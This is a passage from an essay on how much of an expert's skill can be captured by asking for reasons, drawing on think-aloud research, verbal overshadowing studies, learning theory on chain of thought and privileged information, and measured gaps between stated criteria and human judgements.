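The psychologists Ericsson and Simon accepted many of these results but thought they discredited only certain ways of asking. Their paper *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) proposes a model in which whatever a person attends to stays briefly in short-term memory, and he can report it directly. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in his head can say "315" when he has multiplied 45 by 7, because he has to keep that number in mind for the next step. He can't say how he knew that three and four make seven, because he recalled the answer without any intermediate steps to attend to.

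The model distinguishes three levels of speech:

- At Level 1, a person voices thoughts that are already in words.
- At Level 2, he also puts images or other wordless thoughts into words, which takes time.
- At Level 3, he selects, infers or explains, so he has to think about things that the task itself did not require.

Ericsson and Simon predicted that the third level would change the course of a person's thinking and that the first two would not, though the second might slow it down. In one experiment they reviewed, 40 people thought aloud while learning which feature of a pair of letters mattered, and 20 worked silently. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who talked took about 50% longer.

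The model also explains several of Nisbett and Wilson's results. The shoppers could not remember why they had picked the right-hand stockings rather than those they would have picked from another arrangement, because they had never compared the two. Other questions encouraged people to theorize. After an experiment with electric shocks, for example, the interviewer told people that they had taken more shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" One of them replied that he used to build radios and might have got used to shocks, an answer he could give without recalling what he had been thinking.

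The two sides also disagreed about a puzzle in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once, which they could do by tying a weight to one cord and swinging it. The experimenter, Norman Maier, gave a hint by casually setting a cord in motion, and people typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson doubted even those reports, because people who had first seen a useless hint credited the useless one. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned the hint, while people for whom the solution had come all at once did not, as the model predicts when a cue leads straight to an answer.

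This defence of spoken reports applies to think-aloud reports, which stay at the first two levels, so it gives little support for relying on justifications, which are Level 3 reports. When Christiano's Go player has to explain each move, he must supply a reason even if he had none in mind when he chose it. If the move came to him by recognition, as many of an expert's moves seem to, the model implies that he had no intermediate thought to report.

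*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox, Ericsson and Best, tested the distinction between thinking aloud and describing or explaining one's thoughts and actions. It covered 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants, each comparing people who spoke while they worked with people who did the same task silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03, where zero means no effect), while describing or explaining improved it on average. Both kinds of speech tended to make people slower.

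Ericsson helped write both the theory and the meta-analysis, though the comparisons in the meta-analysis came from many researchers. An average near zero can also include exceptions. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning about visual patterns. The evidence is still good enough to treat thinking aloud and giving reasons as different ways of collecting data, with different risks.

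### When explaining changes the decision

Having to give reasons can make people think harder. In a 1962 experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Those who had to state a reason for every move solved the practice puzzles in fewer moves and then did much better on a harder one. In a later experiment, people who gave their reasons silently showed the same reduction in moves, so the improvement came from looking for reasons and not from speaking.

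The closest their review comes to a test on experts is an unpublished study of clinical psychologists, who judged two series of patient profiles. During the second series, some of them also had to explain their judgements. Linear models like the one fitted to the Plymouth doctors' ratings, when fitted to one series, predicted judgements in the other less well for the psychologists who explained than for those who didn't. Those who explained seem to have changed how much weight they gave to the facts, and they took two or three times as long. The study doesn't establish whether their judgements got better or worse, but a developer would have recorded a different policy from the one they normally used.

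In some tasks, people who explain themselves do worse. *Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) describes an experiment in which people rated strawberry jams. Those who only tasted and rated the jams agreed quite well with professional tasters. Those who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed little with the professionals, but their ratings closely matched their reasons. Asking for reasons can therefore change the judgement to fit them, which makes the reasons accurate. A developer who checked only whether each reason matched its action would rate these data very highly, despite the poor agreement with professionals.

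Schooler and colleagues call this verbal overshadowing: people who put an experience into words come to rely on the parts that they can describe and neglect the rest. They tested whether it affects insight problems, in which people get stuck until they see the problem in a new way. In their first experiment, students worked on each problem for two minutes and then stopped for a minute and a half. Some wrote down how they had been trying to solve it, while others did a crossword. Students who described their strategies solved 35.6% of the problems, compared with 45.8% for those who did the crossword. A second experiment added a group that nobody interrupted:

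| What students did during the break | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Described their strategies | 37.3% |
| Did a crossword | 47.5% |
| Had no break | 51.2% |

The difference was about as large before the break as after it. In the first experiment, the difference was not statistically reliable in either half alone, but the pattern suggests that students who know they will have to explain themselves may already work differently.

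In two further experiments, Schooler and colleagues found that plain thinking aloud also reduced success on insight problems but had no effect on ordinary ones. Ericsson and Simon's model does not predict this. Ericsson (2002) blamed overshadowing on instructions that prescribe what people must say. Other psychologists defended the "business as usual" view that people solve insight problems by the same reportable steps as any others. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, noted that Schooler's ordinary problems were mostly verbal, while at least two of his three insight problems in the key experiments involved spatial thinking. The harm might therefore have come from describing spatial thoughts.

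They separated the two possibilities by giving 80 students 32 problems, eight each of verbal insight, spatial insight, ordinary verbal and ordinary spatial problems. Half the students thought aloud. Thinking aloud did no more harm on insight problems than on ordinary ones, but it somewhat impaired performance on spatial problems and somewhat improved it on verbal ones. They also cite two earlier failures to find the effect, by Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg on one insight problem and by Weisberg on three others. Together these results make it doubtful that thinking aloud damages insight in particular. They bear less on Schooler's first two experiments, because students in those had to describe their strategies, which is closer to giving a justification.

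Overshadowing has replicated better in memory for faces, where Schooler first reported it. In 2014, dozens of laboratories jointly repeated an experiment in which people watched a video of a robbery and some of them described the robber before trying to pick him out of a line-up. Writing a description reduced correct identifications by about 16 percentage points when people did it 20 minutes after the video and saw the line-up soon afterwards, but by only about four points when they did it straight after the video and then waited.

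For physical skill, the main evidence is a 2008 experiment by Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson. Eighty golfers practised an unfamiliar putt until they had holed it three times in a row. They then spent five minutes either describing their putting in detail or doing an unrelated verbal task, and tried to hole three in a row again. Among the more skilled golfers, those who had described their putting needed roughly twice as many attempts as the others. Describing it made no reliable difference to the less skilled golfers. This fits the idea that words interfere most with a skill that no longer depends on them. But the more skilled golfers were only of intermediate standard, there were about 20 people in each group, and the task was new to all of them. We therefore can't assume that the effect would be as large for professional golfers, or for experts in other physical skills such as surgery.

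Having to explain an action can change what an expert does, sometimes for the better. If a Go player finds a better move because he has to explain it, the AI gets a better move to imitate. The danger that the change is for the worse is greatest when a skill depends on perception or feel, because an expert who has to justify himself may prefer actions that are easy to defend.

### During the act, afterwards, or from a second expert?

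A developer can collect reasons at different times and from different people:

| Source of the reason | Truth about what moved the expert | Cost | Effect on the recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert thinks aloud during the act | Good for thoughts in attention, but misses recognition and automatic steps | Slower work, and someone has to pick the reasons out of the speech | Usually small |
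| The expert justifies the action during the act | Uncertain, because the reason may change the decision | High, since explaining can double or triple the time | May improve or damage it |
| The expert reports straight afterwards | Fair for short actions if he recalls and does not theorise | Extra time after each action | None on that action, unless he expected the question, but possibly some on the next |
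| A second expert explains the action later | Weak, because he can only infer the motive | A second expert's time, though he can work from old records | None |

An expert questioned during the task has the least time to forget, but the form of the question matters more than the timing. Even at the same moment, "say whatever you are thinking" and "justify this move" produce different data. Thinking aloud is also impractical in some jobs. Ericsson and Simon found that people stop talking when a task demands most of their attention, so a surgeon who can talk while operating will probably fall silent at difficult points, and the record would then have the least detail about the hardest decisions.

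A report made straight afterwards doesn't interfere with the action, but it depends on memory. It works best when the action took only a few seconds and the question is about that action alone. The Plymouth interviews were close to the worst case, because the doctors had to generalise over 130 decisions that they could not have remembered separately. A developer should also avoid suggesting the answer. A player's unprompted mention of a ladder is better evidence that he thought of it than a "yes" to "Were you worried about the ladder?" The player should also be free to answer "I don't know", because requiring a reason gives him an incentive to rationalise.

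The face experiment suggests that asking for the expert's report immediately, then leaving a gap before the expert does anything similar, could limit the harm to the next action. Nobody has shown that this works for skilled actions. A developer could also ask about only a small random sample of actions and compare the expert's performance with and without questions.

A second expert who explains a move can't remember what the player was thinking. This matters little if the player would only have theorised about his own motives, because an informed observer can theorise just as well. It matters more if the player had a definite plan. But the second expert has time to analyse the position and may give a better reason for the move than the player had, as de Groot did for Keres's capture. Such an explanation may be more useful for teaching an AI good play than an honest account of a hunch. It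 could mislead if the aim is to predict what the player would do in an unfamiliar position, because he may not have been following that reasoning.

The developer can also check these sources against one another. Suppose a second Go player sees only the position and the move, and writes down why he thinks the first player made it. If his reasons keep matching the first player's, those reasons may be true, but they may also be what any good player would say about such a move. The developer has to change the position to tell which. If a player says he placed a stone to break a ladder, the developer can show him a similar position where the ladder no longer works and see whether he still plays there. One such test proves little, since he may have a second reason for the same move, but tests over many positions would show whether his stated reasons predict his moves.

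## How can the share of a policy carried by justifications be defined?

A Go player's stated reasons, such as "good shape", may be true and still account for very little of his play. We could measure how much they account for by how far a reason narrows down the move when the expert supplies it, or by how well a learner plays in new positions after learning only from the reasons. The two measures can differ widely, even for the same expert and the same words.

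### How far a reason narrows down the move

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A choice between two equally likely options has one bit of uncertainty, and each doubling of the number of options adds another, so eight equally likely options have three bits.

Suppose an expert always plays one particular move in a given position, but eight moves look equally good to the learner. He has four possible reasons, and each fits a different pair of the eight moves. Once he gives his reason, two moves remain, which is one bit. The reason has removed two of the three bits, so its information share is 2/3. In general:

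information share = I(A;J|S) / H(A|S)

Here A is the expert's action, J is his justification, S is the situation, and the vertical bar means "given". H(A|S) is the average uncertainty about the action for someone who knows the situation. I(A;J|S) is the average amount by which that uncertainty falls when they also learn the justification. The remaining uncertainty is the unexplained remainder, the part of the policy that the justifications do not convey.

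If the expert in the example always plays the same move in a given position, then anyone who understood his play perfectly would know the move from the position alone. H(A|S) would be zero, and the share would be zero divided by zero. The three bits measure the learner's uncertainty about the move, so the definition has to take the learner into account.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show how to do this. They define uncertainty relative to V, the set of models that an observer is able to use:

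H_V(A|S) = the lowest average of −log f(A|S) that any model f in V can achieve

The term f(A|S) is the probability the model gives to the action the expert took, so a model that often gives that action a low probability gets a high average. If V contains every possible model, this is the ordinary entropy of information theory. Their example is an intercepted message in code. A reader with unlimited computing power could learn the enemy's plans from it, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing. Decoding the message creates usable information, although it adds no information in the ordinary sense.

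The information share therefore depends on the learner as well as the expert, and it can change even when the expert's moves and words stay the same. If the learner learns to find the right pair of moves by itself, the reason removes no uncertainty and its share drops from 2/3 to zero. If the learner instead works out which move is better within each pair, but not which pair is right, it has four candidates left. The reason then identifies the right move, and its share rises to 100%.

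### How well a learner plays from the reasons

The alternative is to train a learner on the words and see how it performs:

recovered share = (score from words alone − baseline) / (score from full data − baseline)

The baseline is what the learner would score by guessing, and the full data include the expert's recorded actions.

In new positions, the learner has to work out the expert's reason itself, because he isn't there to give it. Suppose it gets the reason right 60% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, and that a wrong reason never leads to the expert's move. Even with the right reason, it has to choose between two moves, so it matches the expert in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of positions. If it guessed the reason, it would match him in 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If a learner trained on the full data would always match him, the recovered share is (30 − 12.5) / (100 − 12.5), or 20%.

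So the same reasons carry 67% of the policy by one measure and 20% by the other. Part of the difference comes from the units, and part from who supplies the reason:

| | Share of the three bits removed | Moves matched | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learner guesses | 0% | 12.5% | 0% |
| The expert supplies the reason | 67% | 50% | 43% |
| The learner supplies the reason | 42% | 30% | 20% |

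The measure in bits counts narrowing eight moves to two as progress, while the matching score counts only choosing the expert's move, which accounts for the drop from 67% to 43%. The rest of the drop comes from the learner's mistakes about the reason. The 42% assumes that in every new position the learner gives the right reason a probability of 0.6, and so the expert's move a probability of 0.3. The bottom row is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how well the AI will play.

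The recovered share also depends on how good the full-data learner is. If that learner matched the expert in only 65% of positions, the same 30% would count as a recovered share of 33%. The words would be no more useful than before, so the share should be reported with the scores used to calculate it.

Researchers have used similar ratios before. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines the "completeness" of a set of concepts by how accurately one can predict a neural network's output from those concepts alone. *CEBaB* (2022) prints the formula, with the accuracy of random guessing subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator. The 2019 paper also shows by example why such shares don't add up. Suppose the right answer depends on whether an odd number of features are present. Someone who knows all the features but one can do no better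 than guess at random, so those features have a share of zero. Adding the last feature raises the share to 100%, but that feature alone would also have a share of zero. When an expert's clues interact like this, we can't give each remark its own percentage and add them up.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the recovered share to human judgements of texts, from academic papers to jokes. The score is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen rejected one, so the baseline is 0.5. One model is given only ratings of the texts on criteria stated in words, and another is trained directly on the texts and the human judgements. The difference between their scores is the articulability gap.

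They also recalculated their results in bits. The rankings of tasks by share were very similar (a correlation of 0.93), and the models ranked in the same order in 40 of 47 cases. That suggests the choice of units matters less in practice than in the Go example. But in both calculations a language model applied the criteria to each text, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when an expert supplies the reasons and then stops.

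### When a reason names the move

An expert can get a perfect information share by writing "I played here because D4 is the right move." The remark removes all three bits of uncertainty about the move, but it is no more help in other positions than the recorded move alone.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, measured how badly this can mislead. They used true-or-false questions that take several steps of common-sense reasoning, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. People had written relevant facts for each question, for instance that horses are bigger than people. On the plain information measure, these facts scored 0.121, while a sentence that stated the answer scored 0.673. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the maximum for an evenly balanced true-or-false question is about 0.69. A measure based on accuracy had the same flaw, scoring the facts at 0.138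 and the bare answer at 0.406.

The recovered share also has this problem unless the developer removes the action from the words before measuring what they convey. A learner trained on sentences such as "D4 is the right move" is learning from the moves, so its "score from words alone" could equal its score from the full data.

One way to define this share is to credit an explanation only for information that an empty explanation lacks. *REV* (2022) compares each explanation with a "vacuous" one, which leads to the answer without adding anything new. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, however, REV still scored the bare answer above the human-written facts. Their own method uses a small model to find the words that reveal the answer, rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, and trains the evaluating model to ignore them. With this method, the facts scored 0.115, the facts with the answer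 added 0.119, and the answer alone 0.038.

In Go, the words that reveal a move may also explain it. "This stone breaks the ladder" might fit only one point on the board, and so identify the move as surely as "D4" does, but a learner can use the idea in other games. Removing every phrase that identifies the move would also remove some of the best reasons.

The information share can also be too low. A doctor's whole policy might fit into one sentence, which the doctor copies into every patient's record. Because the sentence never changes, it doesn't help anyone tell one decision from another, and I(A;J|S) is zero. Yet a learner that can read and apply the sentence needs nothing else. The formula leaves out the value of such a rule because it is defined for an observer who already knows how situations, words and actions go together, which a learner has to find out.

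Two sets of labels can share all their information even when the learner gets every label wrong. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026), one language model labeled texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. Another model saw some of the labels and tried to write down the criterion. The researchers then compared the labels that the original and rewritten criteria gave to new texts. If the rewritten criterion reversed every label, the two sets would share all their information but agree on none of the texts. Such reversals were rare, accounting for 1.3% of the information that got through, but they are a reason to report accuracy as well.

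### Explanations that the learner sees only in training

Christiano's main claim was that the reasons would speed up learning, but neither share measures how many fewer recorded decisions a learner would need if it had them. Statisticians had already studied a similar question. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) describes learning with a teacher who supplies "privileged" information about each training example, which the learner will not have when it makes its own decisions. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides adapted from that paper, gives a medical example. The learner has to predict from a patient's current symptoms how a treatment will turn out in a year, but in training it also sees how the symptoms developed over the first three months. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) points out that a teacher's explanation of an example can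 play the same role.

Vapnik's method builds on the support vector machine, a program that separates two classes of examples by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. When the classes overlap, some examples have to violate the margin, and the program must estimate the size of each violation, called its slack. *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) explains that if an oracle revealed the slacks, the gap between the program's boundary and the best possible one would shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, instead of the usual 1/√N. The program could then learn as much from 100 examples as it normally would from 10,000. Vapnik's method uses the teacher's information as a substitute for the oracle.

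A Go teacher does something similar when he says, "I would normally extend here, but the ladder doesn't work." The learner can then treat the move as an exception instead of distorting its general rule to fit the move.

Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, prove the faster rate only for privileged information that meets certain conditions. According to *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023), their result applies when the learner uses the privileged information through a low-dimensional class of functions. A few ratings per move would fit that description much better than free text.

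Unlike in Christiano's proposal, a learner with privileged information never has to produce an explanation when it acts, so it can't go wrong by choosing a false one. However, this also leaves its developers with no explanation to inspect.

### How many examples can the reasons save?

More recent theory deals with learners that produce the intermediate steps themselves. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) consider a system that applies one fixed rule T times. Each application adds a token (a word or part of a word) to the text, and the last token is the answer. The learner sees either the answers alone or all the steps.

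The number of examples a learner needs depends on D, the VC dimension of the set of candidate rules. D measures the set's flexibility as the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. The number of examples needed can grow in proportion to T × D when the learner sees only answers, but the number guaranteed to be enough grows only as D × log T when it also sees the steps. If D is 10 and T is 100, these come to 1,000 and about 46, though both figures leave out constants and so are not actual numbers of examples. Joshi and colleagues prove that, for some sets of rules, a learner that sees only answers, and fewer than T × D / 2 of them (here 500), can have at least an 80% chance of being wrong on at least a quarter of new inputs.

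Seeing the steps doesn't always improve the guarantee. When the set of candidates is finite and measured by counting them, the bound is the same with or without the steps. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that later work removed the dependence on T for learners that see the steps, but introduced another factor that depends on the set of rules.

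These results apply only partly to an expert's justifications. In the model, the steps produce the answer, but an expert may choose a move on other grounds and write his reason afterwards. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) also counts the whole output as wrong if a single token is wrong, although an expert could give the same reason in many different words. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) allows the steps to be random, and proves that learning M steps to a given accuracy takes no more examples than learning a single step M times as accurately.

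Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, come closest to measuring what reasons are worth to a learner. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.) They consider the true rule and a rival whose actions differ from it in more than a fraction ε of situations. The learner can rule out the rival as soon as it sees an example where the rival would have given a different action or a different reason. Their CoT information, written here as C(ε), measures how easy this is for the rival that is hardest to rule out:

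C(ε) = the smallest value, over all such rivals, of −ln P(same reason and same action)

If the number of candidate rules is |H|, the number of examples that is enough to learn from is:

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / C(ε)

The learner then has an error of at most ε in its actions, with probability at least 1 − δ. This is because a given bad rival agrees with all m examples with probability at most e^(−m × C(ε)). Multiplying by the number of candidates gives an upper limit on the chance that any bad rival does so, and the formula sets that limit to δ.

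The bound assumes that:

- the set of candidates is finite;
- one candidate reproduces both the expert's actions and his reasons exactly;
- the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the situations the learner will meet later;
- the learner picks a candidate that agrees with every action and every reason it has seen.

Suppose there are a million candidates, an allowed error of 1% and a 5% chance of failure. If the learner sees only actions, the hardest rival to rule out might agree with the expert 99% of the time, so C(ε) is about 0.01 and the learner needs about 1,670 examples. Now suppose the learner also sees reasons, and every bad rival would give a different reason or action in at least 20% of positions. For example, a rule that ignores ladders might produce nearly all the same moves but different reasons in many positions. C(ε) then rises to 0.22, and about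 75 examples are enough.

This measure gives sensible results in the extreme cases. If the reason only names the move, two rules that agree on the move also agree on the reason, so the reason does not reduce the number of examples needed. If the reason states the whole rule, C(ε) is infinite and one example is enough. The information share gives the opposite result in both cases.

### What happens when the reasons are incomplete or false?

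Two rules may disagree about which arrangements of stones are efficient but produce the words "good shape" in the same positions, so that only the moves can distinguish them. Because C(ε) depends on the rival that is hardest to rule out, one such pair brings the bound back to about 1,670 examples.

That is too pessimistic if the reasons still eliminate most of the other candidates. Suppose only 1,000 of the million candidates give the same reasons as the expert, and the reasons expose the rest as quickly as before. Applying the same proof to each group separately gives about 990 examples in total. The reasons now save about 40% of the examples, compared with over 95% when they were complete. The learner needs nearly all of the 990 examples to learn the part of the policy that nobody explained.

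The bound requires reasons to be predictable but not true, so a false reason doesn't necessarily do harm. If a doctor mentions family history whenever a patient has one, every candidate rule can learn to do the same, and the remark doesn't affect the choice between them. A player who mistakenly calls every weak shape a "ladder" even gives the learner a reliable label for weak shapes. But the bound covers only the learner's actions, not whether its reasons can be used to diagnose mistakes.

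False or erratic reasons do more damage when no candidate rule can reproduce them. Altabaa and colleagues give an extreme example in which some candidate matches every action but none ever matches a reason. A learner that minimises errors in the action and reason together then scores all the candidates as equally bad and may choose any of them. Ignoring the reasons would have preserved the usual guarantee. The failure is total because a nearly right reason gets no credit. A system trained on probabilities, as in Christiano's procedure, would get partial credit and be unlikely to fail so completely.

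Taking reasons from several experts raises a related problem. Interviewing several surgeons recovers steps that a single surgeon omits, but the standard guarantee assumes that all the reasons come from one fixed reasoner, as *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) makes clear. If two Go masters explain the same move differently, no single rule reproduces both explanations. A developer could at least record who gave each reason and include that name in the situation given to the system.

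## How large has that share turned out to be when measured?

Researchers have measured how much words convey by giving a practised person's instructions to beginners, and by comparing stated criteria with models trained directly on human judgements. None of the studies below used the single-action justifications Christiano proposed, so their figures are only a rough guide to how much those would convey.

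### Instructions for an unseen partner

In a teach-aloud experiment, a person practises a task and stops at intervals to record instructions for a beginner he never meets. The beginner then attempts the task using only those instructions. The closer the beginner's score is to the practised person's, the more of the skill the instructions conveyed.

Robert Mathews, William Stanley and colleagues at Louisiana State University published two sets of these experiments in 1989. *Role of Implicit and Explicit Processes in Learning from Examples* used an artificial grammar, a set of invented rules for stringing letters together. On each trial people saw five strings, chose the one they thought followed the rules, and found out whether they were right. Nobody told them the rules, but with practice they became good at choosing. Partners who had only the recorded instructions did better than chance,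 but are usually reported to have done only about half as well as the people who had practised.

"Half as well" can make the instructions look better than they were, because guessing among five strings gives the right answer 20% of the time. If the practised people scored 70% and their partners 35%, the recovered share would be (35 − 20) / (70 − 20), or 30%.

The result also depends on the kind of rule. In later experiments in the same paper, each letter in the first half of a string determined a letter in the second half. People learned little about this rule by memorising examples. They had to look for it deliberately, and people who find a rule that way can usually state it.

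*Insight Without Awareness*, the other 1989 paper, used a simulated sugar factory. The player sets the number of workers and tries to keep output at a target. He doesn't know the equation that determines the output:

output = 2 × workers − previous output + a random error of −1, 0 or 1

Workers are counted in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. Suppose the target is 9 and the last output was 7. The seemingly sensible choice, a workforce of 9, gives 18 − 7 = 11, and keeping it at 9 then gives 18 − 11 = 7. Apart from the random error, output will alternate between 11 and 7 until the player changes the workforce.

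Players learned to control the factory long before they could tell anyone else how to do it. Some improved suddenly, but the instructions they gave just after improving helped beginners no more than those they had given just before. Their instructions became useful only after several hundred trials. In the driving example, the stated steps came before the skill, but the factory players began with no steps to state and could put some of their skill into words only later. A developer who collected reasons from people who had only just become competent might therefore get little of use.

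Yet one sentence can tell someone how to control the factory: choose the number halfway between the last output and the target. This works from any starting point, because doubling that number and subtracting the last output always gives the target. In the example, the last output is 7 and the target is 9, so the number to choose is 8, and 16 − 7 = 9. When the researchers gave beginners this rule, the beginners controlled the factory much better than people who had received no help. The early instructions failed because the players hadn't put the rule into words.

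These experiments measure what a particular beginner can do with the instructions, which may differ from what the instructions contain. In the factory task, the beginner also sees the output after every decision and can learn from it, so part of his score may not come from the instructions. The people giving instructions had practised for hours, whereas an expert has usually practised for years.

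### Stated criteria against thousands of examples

The experimenters knew the rules behind the grammar and factory tasks, but nobody has such rules for what makes a short story good. Spangher and colleagues therefore used a model trained on human judgements as their standard for how much could be predicted. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts in seven fields. People had already judged these texts for their own purposes, such as when an editor accepted a paper, a magazine picked a story or readers voted for a joke. Of the 317 million judgements, the dataset records about 16 million individually and the rest only as totals of votes and other reactions.

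The dataset has 42 tasks, each of which is to predict one kind of judgement. For each task the researchers aimed to build:

- a set of programs that check things automatically, such as whether a change to some software makes failing tests pass;
- a larger set that adds criteria in words, such as whether every inference in a proof is warranted, which a language model scores by reading the text;
- a full model, trained directly on the texts and the human judgements, with the criteria scores as extra input where they helped.

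They used automated methods to find the criteria. In one method, they gave a language model texts for which the existing criteria had produced the wrong judgment and asked it for better ones. They also drew on 53,413 criteria from published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They then reworded the criteria until rewording stopped helping.

The programs alone captured between 13% and 80% of what the full model could predict. Even in mathematics, automatic correctness checks barely predicted which answer a questioner on a question-and-answer site would accept. They scored at most 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while worded criteria scored about 0.65.

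### Criteria that nobody has found yet

A gap between the criteria and the full model may only mean that the search stopped too soon. To estimate what it missed, Spangher and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals they haven't caught. If nearly everything in the last trap belongs to a species already on the list, few species are probably left to find. If most of the catch is new, many are. For criteria, the limit on the value still to be found is:

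missing value ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

G is how much the latest round of searching improved the score, and μ is the fraction of that round's proposals that were new. If the round added 0.004 and 60% of its proposals were new, the limit is 0.004 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.006. If 90% were new, the limit is 0.036.

The formula assumes that the search tends to find valuable criteria first, so one very good criterion found late could push the gain above the limit. The researchers tested this by cutting earlier searches short at 30 points and checking how much the later rounds had added. The gain stayed within the limit every time.

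For some tasks, the limit on what missing criteria could add is too high to rule them out as the cause of the gap. In predicting which press releases journalists would pick up, the criteria scored 0.749 and the full model 0.774, a difference of 0.025, but missing criteria could have added up to 0.13. The limit was above 0.05 in five of the ten tasks with such an estimate, and Spangher and colleagues mark those gaps as ones that more searching could narrow. The estimate also covers only criteria that the same kind of search would find, so it could miss some that an experienced editor might suggest but no language model would propose.

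Poor wording and weak judges seem less likely to explain the gaps. The researchers estimate that perfect wording of the criteria would add at most 0.05 and a perfect judge at most 0.031. They report that the full model would stay ahead in every case.

### The votes on a story forum

On r/WritingPrompts, a forum on the website Reddit, people post ideas for stories, others write them, and readers vote. Programs scored 0.609 at predicting which stories got more votes, and adding worded criteria raised this to 0.665. Going from 8 criteria to 144 had added about 0.06, and the curve was levelling off at 0.668. The full model scored 0.792, so the criteria's share was:

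(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 57%

The criteria did not convey the remaining 43%. The full model did more than combine the same criteria in a better way. The researchers took the part of its score that they could not reconstruct from the criteria and added it to the criteria model. This raised the criteria model's score from 0.665 to 0.773, closing 85% of the gap between the two models.

However, the full model may use cues that have little to do with how good a story is. The researchers removed some of these, such as automatic notices, from the texts before training. They then listed 70 more for this task, including blank lines, very short paragraphs and the number of dialogue marks, and subtracted from the model's score whatever these could predict. This lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.737 and raised the criteria's share to 0.165 / 0.237, or 70%.

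That correction probably goes too far. Readers may like short paragraphs because they give a story pace, and subtracting the effect of paragraph length then takes away some real quality. Spangher and colleagues prefer to ask how much the full model adds to a predictor that already has both the criteria and the suspect cues. It adds 0.099. The size of the unexplained part therefore depends on the treatment of the cues:

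| Treatment of the suspect cues | What the full model adds to the criteria | Share the criteria do not convey |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.127 | 43% |
| Give them to the predictor first | 0.099 | 34% |
| Subtract them from the full model | 0.072 | 30% |

On this forum the gap remains under every treatment, but in most other tasks the subtraction removes it. The researchers tried it on 13 tasks, and in ten the full model's score fell to or below that of the worded criteria. In predicting which papers a machine-learning conference would accept, for instance, the full model fell from 0.777 to 0.654, while the criteria scored 0.668. In predicting citations, it fell from 0.884 to 0.773 and stayed ahead of the criteria at 0.724, but the criteria's share rose from 58% to 82%. One of the listed cues for citations was fashionable vocabulary. The share depends heavily on whether that is treated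 as a distraction or as part of what makes researchers cite a paper, which is a matter of judgement.

Spangher and colleagues regard the ten results as uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality. That is reasonable, but it means only three tasks have a gap that remains under the harshest test, and one of those gaps is just 0.005.

### Averages and single tasks

The shares that Spangher and colleagues report for whole fields use the full model's score before the subtraction. Only 28 tasks have both a usable full model and a criteria score. Averaging the shares for those tasks gives:

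| Field | Tasks | Average share conveyed by criteria | Lowest share for one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 89% | 72% (accepting a code change) |
| Mathematics | 4 | 88% | 74% (votes on answers) |
| Law and policy | 2 | 86% | 85% (changing a proposed rule) |
| Journalism | 4 | 85% | 68% (reactions to tweets) |
| Humour | 5 | 83% | 68% (moderators removing posts) |
| Creative writing | 5 | 67% | 27% (moderators removing posts) |
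| Academic papers | 3 | 61% | 58% (citations) |

Criteria can therefore convey at least 85% of preference in software on average and still miss 28% of it in one software task. With two to five tasks per field, one unusual task can also change the average a lot.

The 27% share in creative writing comes from predicting which posts moderators had removed from four forums, pooled together. The criteria scored 0.606 on the pooled posts but 0.837 on one of the forums, r/books, alone. Much of the apparent gap between the criteria and the full model therefore probably reflects differences between the forums' rules, which a moderator could state. Without this task, the average share for creative writing would be 77%. The share is 100% for predicting which very short stories made an annual list of the best, because the full model did no better than the criteria.

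The gap also seems to depend on who judges. Criteria conveyed the most when editors or juries picked a few winners and the least when a crowd voted. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each decision (a correlation of 0.46). Spangher and colleagues link this to Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge. If they are right, the figures for crowds are a poor guide to the skill of a single surgeon or Go player.

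People can sometimes name the missing part. Two annotators compared texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did with texts where the gap was small. They often noticed clear writing, a twist, or novelty, but found it hard to say more than that. "Is the idea new?" is a good criterion, but applying it requires knowledge of what other people have written. Judging "good shape" in Go also requires knowledge that the term itself doesn't supply.

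### What the shares imply for experts' reasons

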